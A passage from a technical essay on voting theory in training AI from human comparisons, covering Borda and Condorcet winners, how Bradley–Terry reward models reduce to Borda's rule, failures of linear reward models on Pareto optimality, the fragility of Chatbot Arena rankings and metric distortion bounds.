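**Borda winner.** It is enough to compare each option with randomly chosen opponents and track how often it wins. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) proves that little improvement on this method is possible without further assumptions about the shares. The paper contrasts this with finding a Condorcet winner, where the best bounds then known on the number of comparisons grew at least with K². Later work on finding Condorcet winners has removed that disadvantage.

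Borda needs many judgments when average shares are close. In the four-response table, B averages 52.7 percent and A averages 51.7. By Hoeffding's inequality, separating them takes about 88,000 judgments for each, over 200 times as many as it takes to show that B is a Copeland winner.

Close contests matter less for the **von Neumann winner**. If every estimated share is within 5 points of the true one, no option can beat the lottery calculated from the estimates by more than 55–45 on average. For four options, about 6,600 judgments are enough for this, however close the majorities are. The lottery's probabilities may still differ noticeably from the true ones. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues proved the regret bound shown in the table.

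In *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, Laslier and Laslier (2018) studied a simpler way to reach a lottery. An urn starts with one ball for each option. In each round, three balls are drawn with replacement, the winner of the first two is compared with the third, and a ball is added for the final winner. The proportions in the urn converge to a lottery that no option beats. With two draws per round, they can cycle forever without converging. Each comparison in this model reveals the majority's choice, not one voter's, so the result is Kreweras's version of the lottery, which ignores the size of majorities.

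### Pairs that nobody compares

When some pairs have no data, an option is a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling in the missing results, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. After the knockout among eight responses, the last one left was the only possible Condorcet winner, but it took four more contests to make it a necessary winner.

Suppose nobody compares B with C in the three-response table. A has beaten both, so it is the necessary Condorcet winner. Under Borda's rule, however, all three are possible winners. A has 120 points, while B and C have 40 each plus the percentage each would get against the other. B wins if it would get more than 80 percent against C, C wins if B would get less than 20 percent, and A wins in between.

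Now suppose the missing pair is A and B. Everyone prefers B to C, and 40 percent prefer C to A. If voters' preferences are consistent, that 40 percent must prefer B to A, so A's share against B is at most 60 percent. A then gets at most 120 points and B at least 140, which makes B the necessary Borda winner. The missing comparison can't change that result, but it still determines whether A or B is the Condorcet winner.

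With thousands of responses and only a few judgments on each, nearly every response could still be the winner. Developers therefore use a model to estimate the missing comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score per option explains its share of the judgments against every other option, so if B and C do equally well against A, it predicts a 50–50 split between them. In the three-response table, the true split between B and C is 100–0. A model fitted without the comparisons between B and C ranks A first, while one fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair ranks B first.

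According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model must also generalise in three ways: to responses nobody judged, to new prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population.

Assuming a Bradley–Terry model does little to reduce the number of comparisons needed when developers can choose which pairs to compare. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) proves that the assumption reduces the comparisons needed for a ranking by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no option is preferred to another close to 0 or 100 percent of the time. In the paper's experiments, methods built on such models could do badly when the assumption was false. The case for a model is stronger when the data are already fixed and sparse. In simulated tournaments with a true ranking, the smoothed version of Kemeny's rule by Lanctot and colleagues came closest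 to that ranking when at least 59 percent of the data was missing. The simulation doesn't show what happens when voters disagree and there is no true ranking.

### How often each opponent appears

An option's Borda score is its average share against the opponents it meets, so it depends on how often each opponent appears. Halpern and colleagues define the score in this way for AI training, using the distribution from which developers draw the responses to compare. Here are the win rates in the three-response table for two samples of comparisons:

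| Comparisons of A–B, A–C and B–C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| 450, 100, 100 | 60% | 51% | 20% |

Voters have the same preferences in both rows. B does well in the first row because half its comparisons are against C, which it always beats. In the second row, most of its comparisons are against A. A takes the lead once A and B are compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, and the winner under a fitted Bradley–Terry model changes at the same point. Duplicate options have a similar effect.

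Comparing some pairs more often than others doesn't bias rules that look at each pair separately, such as ranked pairs or minimax, though rarely compared pairs have noisier shares. For Borda, developers can avoid the bias by averaging the pairs' shares with equal weight, if every pair has data. Equal weighting matters especially after adaptive comparison. RUCB, for example, deliberately compares strong options with each other, so their raw win rates understate how well they would do against the whole list.

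### Different annotators for different pairs

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the population that developers sample. Collecting more comparisons therefore doesn't correct for unrepresentative annotators or for having different annotators judge different pairs, the problems that Dai and Fleisig raise.

The three-response table comes from a bloc of 60 voters who rank A-B-C and a bloc of 40 who rank B-C-A. Suppose the annotators for A–B and B–C match this mix, but only 45 percent of those who judge A–C come from the first bloc. In the data, A then beats B 60–40, B beats C 100–0 and C beats A 55–45. This is a cycle, although A is the Condorcet winner in the population and neither bloc has circular preferences. Collecting 18,400 judgments per pair from the same pools would only make the false cycle look more certain.

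In this example, each percentage point of error in the mix of annotators moves the share by a point, so an error of just over one point could reverse a 51–49 majority. Paying for 18,400 judgments makes sense only if recruitment is that accurate, or if developers record annotators' groups and reweight their answers. For closely contested choices, better recruitment may help more than extra judgments.

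### How secure is first place?

A few votes can separate first place from second in public rankings of AI models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Refitting confirmed every change they report, but the method can miss others. They also tested other comparison sites and two sports.

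| Data | Votes or matches | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.2%) |

For comparison, if X leads Y by 55 to 45 percent among 740 voters, someone would have to remove 75 of X's votes, about 10 percent of all votes, to put Y ahead.

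The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them would have moved it from second place to first. A ranking of at least 45 models has at least 990 pairs, so the site had at most 58 votes per pair on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error on a typical pair is about 18 percentage points. The ranking therefore depends on the Bradley–Terry model to combine evidence across pairs, and in that model an unexpected loss to a weak opponent counts heavily.

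These figures show that the leading scores were almost equal. They don't give the probability that the wrong model came first, because removing the most damaging votes is a harsher test than drawing a new random sample. Huang and colleagues found the same sensitivity in rankings that account for statistical uncertainty, where a sole leader could lose that status after a few votes were removed. The basketball result suggests that close competition at the top causes this sensitivity, not anything peculiar to votes on AI.

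Developers choosing one option don't always need to know which of two nearly equal options is better. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe methods that stop once they find an option that is probably within a chosen distance of the best. For example, a developer could accept any option that no rival beats by more than 55–45, and would then not need to settle a 51–49 contest. No response in the four-response table meets that standard, because even D loses to B by 60–40.

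## Which rule does training on human comparisons apply?

Standard reward model training applies Borda's rule if every response can have its own score and every pair gets the same number of comparisons. This follows from how developers measure the fit between the scores and the data.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response X a score r(X) and predicts that a fraction σ(r(X) − r(Y)) of voters prefer X to Y, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. It predicts a 50–50 split when the scores are equal, 73–27 when X's score is higher by 1, and 95–5 when it is higher by 3.

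Training looks for the scores with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. If developers know the population's pairwise shares P, the Bradley–Terry loss is

L(r) = −Σ P(X preferred to Y) × log σ(r(X) − r(Y)),

added up over all pairs in both orders.

With only two responses, the scores can fit the data exactly. If 60 percent of voters prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when A's score leads B's by 0.41, because σ(0.41) ≈ 0.6. With three or more responses, an exact fit may not be possible, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, and the voters' shares need not follow that pattern.

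### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose each response has a free score, meaning that training can change it without affecting any other. The proof has three steps:

1. Raise r(X) slightly. For each rival Y, the loss changes at the rate σ(r(X) − r(Y)) − P(X preferred to Y), which is the predicted share minus the true one.
2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero. The shares the model predicts for X therefore have the same total as X's true shares, which is X's Borda score.
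3. Let f(s) be the sum of σ(s − r(Y)) over all responses Y, including X itself. Comparing X with itself adds σ(0) = ½, so f(r(X)) equals X's Borda score plus ½. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with s, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof for any distribution of opponents and trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2024.

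For the three-response table, the fitted scores are about −0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.55 for C. (Only the gaps matter, so any one score can be set to zero.)

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two shares add up to 120 in both columns, as step 2 requires, but both predictions are 18 points off. Fitting B's unanimous win over C takes a large gap between their scores, and fitting A's narrower win over C takes a small one. The model can fit both results only by scoring B above A, so it predicts that most voters prefer B to A when most prefer A to B. More data would not correct this, because the scores were already fitted to the exact shares.

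The proof assumes that the scores that minimize the loss are finite. They aren't if the responses split into two groups and every voter prefers everything in one group to everything in the other, because the loss then keeps falling as the gap between the groups grows. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty (λ/2) Σ r(X)² to the loss. Step 3 then uses f(s) + λs instead of f(s). This sum also rises with s, so the ranking is still Borda's.

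### From scores to answers

Reward scores affect users only through the policy that developers train on them. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives X a probability proportional to

μ(X) × exp(r(X)/τ),

where μ is again the reference policy and τ the size of the penalty for moving away from it. The Borda winner is therefore the response whose probability grows by the largest factor, which need not make it the most common answer.

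Suppose the reference policy answers the loan question with A 80 percent of the time and with B and C 10 percent each. With τ = 1, the trained policy gives A 83 percent, B 14 percent and C 3 percent. With τ = 0.1, B rises to 73 percent and A falls to 27 percent. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on behaviour when the penalty is weak. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same solution in this ideal case.

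People disagree about whether Borda is a bad rule for this job. Halpern and colleagues point out that it favours responses that do reasonably well against many alternatives and ranks polarising ones lower. They also report the classic criticism that such a rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Developers may want bland answers when they need a single default on a divisive subject, but probably not for creative writing.

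### When standard training follows the majority

Borda and the majority often agree. They always agree if the majority winner of each pair also does at least as well as the loser against every other response. The winner then has the higher Borda score, so a model with free scores ranks every pair as the majority does. Data that follow a Bradley–Terry model meet this condition. The three-response table doesn't, because A beats B but does worse than B against C.

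*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency and *pairwise majority consistency* if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, the rule returns that ranking.

Having only one person judge each pair makes a difference because every share in the data is then either 0 or 100 percent. A response's Borda score becomes the number of rivals it beats, and if the labels contain no cycle, ranking responses by wins reproduces every label.

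But each of these majorities is a single voter. If developers draw one voter at random for each pair in the loan example, the labels put A first 36 percent of the time, put B first 40 percent, and form a cycle the other 24 percent. Training can therefore follow the labels every time and still usually fail to put A first, even though A is the population's Condorcet winner. A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats similar pairs alike, it averages their single labels into something like the population's shares, and training again applies Borda's rule.

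### Replacing shares with majority labels

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's answers as noise. A 60–40 split then enters the data as 100–0. By the same proof, the model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues get the same result by changing the weights in the loss instead.

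In the loan example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. The best scores are not finite, because A now beats both rivals 100–0, but any small penalty on large scores makes them finite and keeps the order. In the four-response table, A, B and C have two wins each and get equal scores. The policy then keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, so whichever of the three was most likely before training remains the most likely.

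Copeland's rule needs the majority preference of the whole population, which small panels only approximate. Suppose many panels of three judge each pair in the loan example. A wins 65 percent of the panels against B and 65 percent against C, while B wins every panel against C. B's average is 68 percent and A's is 65, so B comes first, just as it does without majority labels. With panels of five, A wins 68 percent of the panels in each contest, B's average drops to 66, and A comes first. Majority labels from two or three annotators may therefore change the rule less than developers expect.

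### When responses share a scoring function

Fitting a separate score to each response gives no useful score for a response that nobody has judged. In practice, a reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so changing one score changes others too.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear model. Each response is represented by a list of numbers, its features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the response's score. Ge and colleagues assume that each voter also ranks responses by such a sum, with private weights. The model resembles a common design in which developers take the features from a language model and train only the final step that turns them into a score.

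A linear model can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with one feature each, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2-1-0 and a negative weight ranks them 0-1-2. No weight produces the other four orders, which include both orders with the middle response first. Because of this limit, Ge and colleagues apply pairwise majority consistency only when some set of weights can produce the majority's ranking.

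They prove that Bradley–Terry training can still violate this property in the linear model, and can also violate Pareto optimality, meaning that the fitted model can score Y above X even when every voter prefers X. The theorem also covers a broad family of other convex losses, including the standard hinge and exponential losses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that it can be corrected and the theorem stands.

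When each response's score can be set independently, Bradley–Terry training never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers X to Y, then anyone who prefers Y to some third response also prefers X to it, so X has the higher Borda score.

### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

Suppose annotators judge four responses, E, F, G and H, that differ in detail and warmth. Sixty percent of the annotators care only about detail and rank the responses H-G-E-F. The other 40 percent care only about warmth and rank them E-F-G-H. E has slightly more of both qualities than F, so everyone prefers E to F. The last column gives the scores of the best-fitting linear model, with F set to zero.

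| Response | Detail | Warmth | Average share | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 2 | 60% | 0.51 |
| G | 3 | 4 | 53% | 0.25 |
| F | 2 | 7 | 27% | 0 |
| E | 2.1 | 7.1 | 60% | −0.005 |

The linear model puts E last, below F. It gives detail a weight of about 0.02 and warmth a weight of about −0.07, although no voter dislikes warmth.

This happens because comparisons record which response a voter prefers but not by how much. H has six more points of detail than F, and G has only one more, yet both beat F 60–40. If detail had a large weight, the model would predict a much bigger win for H than for G. Warmth fits the data better, since it falls by three points from F to G and by five from F to H. The model therefore attributes both wins mainly to lower warmth. As a result, E's extra warmth lowers its score more than its extra detail raises it.

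The unanimous vote for E over F works against this only weakly. The two responses are so similar that even a large change in the weights would barely change the gap between their scores, and it would spoil the predictions for the five other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When voters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, which limits how large the weights can get. Pairs whose responses differ greatly, or differ in a direction shared by many other pairs, have more influence on the weights.

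The same example also shows a violation of pairwise majority consistency. The majority's ranking is H-G-E-F, and a model that used only detail would produce it, but the fitted model reverses E and F. It would rank them correctly if E led F by a quarter of a point on both features instead of a tenth.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues show that a version of the loss based on majority preferences satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they also prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Copeland's rule normally satisfies Pareto optimality, so the restriction to linear scores causes the failure. Such a linear rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51–49 one, so when no set of weights can satisfy every majority, it may go against a unanimous preference.

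Their remedy, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, treats unanimous preferences as fixed requirements. As Nasipuri and colleagues describe it, the rule fills the ranking from the top:

1. List the responses in order of their Copeland scores.
2. Go down the list and test whether some set of weights could put that response first while ranking every unanimous pair correctly. Give first place to the first response that passes.
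3. Keep that place fixed and fill second place from the remaining responses in the same way. Continue to the bottom.

In the example, H has three wins, G has two, E has one and F has none. A model that uses only detail ranks H first and E above F, so H passes the test. G, E and F follow in that order, which gives the majority's ranking.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality because every step preserves unanimous preferences. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences form a ranking that some weights can produce, the Copeland order matches that ranking and each response passes its test in turn, so the rule returns it. Ge and colleagues also prove that a response ranked first by a majority of voters comes first, and that a winner still wins after a voter moves it up in their ranking.

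The rule must solve a linear program for each test, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of responses, so 2,000 responses could need about two million tests. The rule also returns nothing if no set of weights ranks every unanimous pair correctly. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each voter's ranking comes from a linear model, but real annotators' rankings may not. In the one-feature example, if everyone ranked the middle response first, the rule could not fill first place.

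### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible scoring function doesn't by itself remove the problem. Bradley–Terry training still violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. They prove that it also violates Pareto optimality when the score comes from a neural network with limited weight sizes and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models.

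In these proofs, the model's size is fixed before the troublesome responses are chosen. The polynomial example uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any given set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each one any score, so the free-score result applies again. Nasipuri and colleagues show that even a linear model can produce every ranking when the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features, unless the features line up in some special way. The failures can therefore occur only when there are many responses relative to the model's flexibility, which is the usual situation in training.

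Hollender and Kraiczy also tried changing the data. In the linear model, a comparison between X and Y depends only on the difference between their features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that training satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two voters differ. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody compared. With such data, each voter's part of the loss falls as the model's weights turn towards that voter's own. A model that got a unanimous preference wrong could not minimise the loss, because its weights could still turn towards all the voters' weights at once. In the example with detail and warmth, the weight on warmth could not be negative.

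Even if the differences cover all directions evenly, Pareto optimality can still fail if their lengths depend on the direction. The lengths can vary, as long as they do so within the same limits and in the same way for every direction and every voter. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before training. Covering all directions evenly is much harder with hundreds of features, because real responses tend to differ in a few common ways, such as how long and how formal they are.

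Pairwise majority consistency still fails with this ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should want this property here. If 51 percent of voters cared only about detail and 49 percent only about warmth, the property would require a model that judged by detail alone, and a shift of two points would require one that judged by warmth alone. Ordinary training gives weight to both. Their argument is reasonable for a scoring function that has to cover many responses, but it doesn't help a developer who needs one response that a majority prefers to each of its rivals.

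### Adding slack to the scores

Nasipuri and colleagues instead require the scores to respect unanimous and majority preferences, and ask how far the scores must then depart from a linear model. They add a separate adjustment, called *slack*, to the linear score of each response in the data. In the one-feature example, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle response give scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle response ranks first.

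A linear program finds the weights with the smallest total slack. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous preference. A solution always exists, even if the voters' rankings don't come from linear models. The adjusted scores satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

But a new response has no slack, so only the linear part can score it, and that part has no such guarantee. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part ranks incorrectly.

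They tested both versions on data in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements on a political or social question. They used 500 questions at a time, giving 2,000 statements, and represented each statement with 768 features. The table compares ordinary linear Bradley–Terry training with the linear part of the second version.

| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | Slack method |
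|---|---|---|
| All unanimous and majority pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | 1.72% |

Nasipuri and colleagues describe the first row as a 16.12 percent reduction, but it is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points, or 92 percent in relative terms.

There are several reasons to be cautious about such a large improvement. The researchers counted reversals on the same pairs used to choose the weights, so the result doesn't show how well the method ranks unseen responses, which is the main purpose of a linear model. With 768 weights for about 3,000 pairs, a method that directly optimises the order of pairs can fit many chance patterns in the sample. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry optimisation after at most 100 steps, which may not have been enough to reach its best fit.

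The slack method's advantage over Bradley–Terry shrank with fewer features. With 500 features, the slack method reversed 13 percent of all pairs and Bradley–Terry 21 percent. With 150, the figures were 23 and 26 percent. But Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs at every size tested from 150 to 500 features, for example 3.3 percent against 5.1 percent with 500. These results therefore don't show that the slack method is better for protecting unanimous preferences.

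### Do these failures matter in practice?

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a short summary of her work with Ge and colleagues, Micha (2025) suggests that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when people's preferences differ. The conflict between Borda and the majority is a stronger reason to do so than the reversal of unanimous preferences.

Training can choose the Borda winner over the Condorcet winner even with ordinary features and a well-fitted model. It happened with three responses and two blocs of voters, and it also happens in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example with five people and three colours. Training is more likely to follow Borda exactly with a larger reward model, because its scores are less constrained. The conflict should be rare where annotators mostly agree, as they do about factual errors, and more common where groups want different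 things. With equal sampling, a model with unconstrained scores never ranks the Condorcet winner last, because that option's average vote share is above 50 percent and so it can't have the lowest Borda score.

Reversed unanimous preferences are a more limited danger. In the published proofs, the two responses in the reversed pair are nearly identical, as are E and F. The scores of E and F differ by 0.005, which changes their relative probability by about 5 percent when τ = 0.1. Larger models can separate more responses, and developers often train the features along with the final step instead of keeping them fixed. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely.

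Unanimous agreement is much more common when the voters are a few written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theory to methods that judge responses separately on principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reversal would then give the higher score to a response that is worse by every principle, which would be hard to excuse however small the gap in scores.

In the deliberation data, the model reversed 2.24 percent of unanimous pairs, so reversals happen outside constructed examples. But those were agreements among five people, and the model was linear on fixed features, so the figure is weak evidence about the reward models that companies use.

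To measure the problem in their own models, developers could have several annotators judge the same pairs, keep some of the unanimous ones out of training, and count how many the trained model reverses. With 500 such pairs, a reversal rate of 2 percent would mean ten reversals, few enough to read one by one. Checking for the conflict with the majority takes more data, because a large group has to judge every pair of responses to the same prompt. Developers could then compare the highest-scoring response with the one that a majority prefers to each of the others, starting with prompts on which they expect people to disagree.

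## How good is the winner for the voters?

A comparison records which option a voter prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60 of 100 voters value response A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal), while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 60–40, but average welfare, the mean of these values, is about 1.9 times as high with B (0.70) as with A (0.36).

A different group of voters could cast the same votes. If the 60 valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40 valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, average welfare would be 0.80 with A and 0.24 with B. Because the votes are identical in both cases, no rule can choose the better response each time. A rule can only limit the loss. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of its choice, over all groups of voters who could have cast the votes, so a distortion of 1 would mean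 that its choice always achieves the best welfare.

Without further assumptions, there is no limit to how much worse the majority winner can be than the other option. If 51 voters value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49 value A at 0 and B at 1, A wins, but B's total value is about 96 times A's. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller value makes the ratio larger. Researchers have restricted voters' preferences in two main ways.

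### Giving every voter the same total

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006. The standard version of their approach scales each voter's values to add up to 1, which gives all voters equal weight. Losses can still be large with this scaling.

Suppose a third of the voters rank P first, a third Q and a third R, and everyone ranks X second. X is both the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others 67–33, and the Borda winner. But each voter might value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. X would then be worthless to everyone, while P would give an average of 0.33. The rankings don't show whether voters consider X a good compromise or worthless, so Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion in this model.

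Plurality does better, with a distortion of at most m² for m options. Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more, so its average welfare is at least 1/m², while no option can average more than 1. According to Shah's *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026), no rule that names one winner can improve on the order of m², but the best lotteries reach the order of √m.

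These limits are too loose to help much in choosing among many responses. Selecting a voting rule by them would also mean using plurality, which few theorists favour and which needs first-place counts that pairwise data don't contain.

### Placing voters and options in a shared space

The other approach, metric distortion, treats voters and options as points in a space, such as a political spectrum. A voter's distance from an option measures how bad that option is for the voter, so voters prefer closer options. The rule doesn't have the distances as input, and its distortion is the worst-case ratio between the voters' average distance from its choice and the lowest average distance for any option.

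Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This excludes cases like the one with 51 nearly indifferent voters. A voter about equally far from A and B must be at least roughly half the A–B distance from each, so neither option can be close to ideal for that voter.

Suppose at least half the voters prefer A to B, and let D be the distance between the two options. Three steps show that A costs at most three times as much as B:

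1. Everyone who prefers A is at least D/2 from B. They make up at least half the voters, so the average distance to B is at least D/4.
2. Choosing A instead of B costs these voters nothing extra. It costs each of the others at most D extra, which adds at most D/2 to the average.
3. D/2 is at most twice the average distance to B, so the average distance to A is at most three times the average distance to B.

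A Condorcet winner either is the lowest-cost option or beats it, so its cost is at most three times the minimum. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, therefore describe a guarantee of 3 as a relaxed version of being a Condorcet winner, which some option meets even when majorities form a cycle.

No rule that picks a winner without using chance can guarantee that the winner's average distance from the voters is less than three times the minimum. Shah gives an example with two voters who disagree about A and B, which are 2 units apart. If one voter is at A and the other is halfway between the options, the average distance is 0.5 to A and 1.5 to B. If the second voter is at B and the first is halfway, the distances are reversed. The votes are the same in both cases, so whichever option the rule chooses could be three times as far from the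 voters, on average, as the other. A coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1, which is twice the minimum.

When there is no Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule has a weaker guarantee. If there are no exact ties, its winner beats each rival or beats another option that beats that rival, because otherwise the rival would have a higher score. Applying the three-step argument twice shows that the winner's total distance from the voters is at most 9 times the minimum, and Anshelevich and colleagues lowered this limit to 5 with a closer analysis. They conjectured that ranked pairs would achieve a limit of 3, but Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala found cases showing that its limit is at least 5.

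Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule with a distortion of 3 in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). A later rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto, gives each option one point per first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. Both rules need information that a pairwise table lacks.

*Best known limits on metric distortion*

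| Information used | Rules that name one winner | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each majority | 5 (Copeland) | 4 |
| Pairwise shares | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 (maximal lotteries) |
| Full rankings | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

A range means that someone has found a rule that achieves the higher figure and proved that no rule can do better than the lower one. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, established both ends of the range for pairwise shares. For the lower end, they built a table of pairwise shares for 17 options that fits 17 different groups of voters. Whichever option a rule picks from this table, it costs at least 3.1828 times the minimum for one of the groups. For the upper end, they designed a rule that compares costs through chains of pairwise results. With five or six options, this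 rule guarantees a cost of at most 3.3346 times the minimum.

*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) shows that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3. No other lottery based on pairwise shares can do better when there are many options. To see why, suppose every pair is tied, and every option is 1 unit from a central point and 2 units from every other option. Half the voters could be at option X and half at the centre, with ties in distance broken so that the voters at the centre rank X last. The average distance from the voters is then 0.5 for X and 1.5 for every other option. The table doesn't identify X, so with ten options any lottery may give X a probability of only one in ten, which makes the expected distance 2.8 times the minimum. This ratio approaches 3 as the number of options grows. Full rankings would show that half the voters put X first.

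In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the 2.1248 limit for lotteries based on full rankings. They credit AI models with the main ideas in their analysis and used a computer to verify part of the proof.

Borda puts no fixed limit on how much farther the winner can be from the voters than the best option is. In the earlier clone example, nine rewrites of B made B the Borda winner although 90 of 100 voters preferred A. If those 90 voters are at A, the other ten are halfway between A and B, and the rewrites are at the same point as B, then the voters' total distance to B is 19 times their total distance to A. More rewrites would allow a larger ratio.

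### What noisy answers reveal

Both approaches assume that voters always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference. In practice, people hesitate over close calls. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model. Each voter values every option between 0 and 1, and prefers X to Y with probability

σ(η × (value of X − value of Y)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Standard training fits one set of scores to everybody, whereas here each voter has their own values. The number η measures how sharply voters distinguish between options.

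| η | Chance of choosing an option worth 0.1 more | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 more | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 61% | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 88% | Nearly 100% | 10 | 100 |

Noisy choices carry information about the intensity of preferences because voters with weaker preferences more often choose the option they like less. In the opening example with η = 4.6, the 60 voters who slightly prefer A choose it 61 percent of the time, and the 40 who strongly prefer B choose B 99 percent of the time. A's share of the choices therefore falls from 60 percent to 37 percent, and B wins.

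The logistic curve flattens as the difference in value grows, so the pairwise shares don't give the average differences exactly, as they would if the chance of choosing an option rose linearly with the difference. With η = 4.6, a difference of 0.1 moves the probability 11 points away from 50–50 and a difference of 1 moves it 49 points, so a preference ten times as strong has only about 4.3 times the effect on the data.

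Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19 percent of voters value A at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 81 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With η = 4.6, every pair is then split almost exactly 50–50, and a slight adjustment makes the ties exact. Average welfare is about 0.19 with A and 0.08 with any other option, a ratio of 2.3. If each voter makes one comparison, the data look like coin tosses and contain no sign that A is special. With many options, any rule will probably miss it. Making the majority's preference weaker and the minority smaller brings the ratio to its limit,

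(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

Maximal lotteries, calculated from the margins as before, achieve exactly this limit. The proof for η = 4.6 is short:

1. A voter's chance of choosing X over Y, minus ½, is never more than 1.149 × (value of X) − 0.49 × (value of Y). The first number is η/4, the steepest slope of the curve, and the second is the effect of a difference of 1.
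2. The same inequality holds for averages over all voters and over random draws from the lottery.
3. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best option, so 1.149 × (welfare of the lottery) − 0.49 × (welfare of the best option) can't be negative. The best option is therefore at most 1.149/0.49 = 2.34 times as good.

Step 3 requires only that the chosen option get at least half the votes against the best option. A Condorcet winner meets this requirement, so every Condorcet-consistent rule has the same guarantee whenever a Condorcet winner exists.

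These results require enough comparisons to estimate the shares accurately. Smaller values of η give better guarantees but bring the shares closer to 50 percent, so it takes more data to tell which option is ahead.

### What standard training can lose

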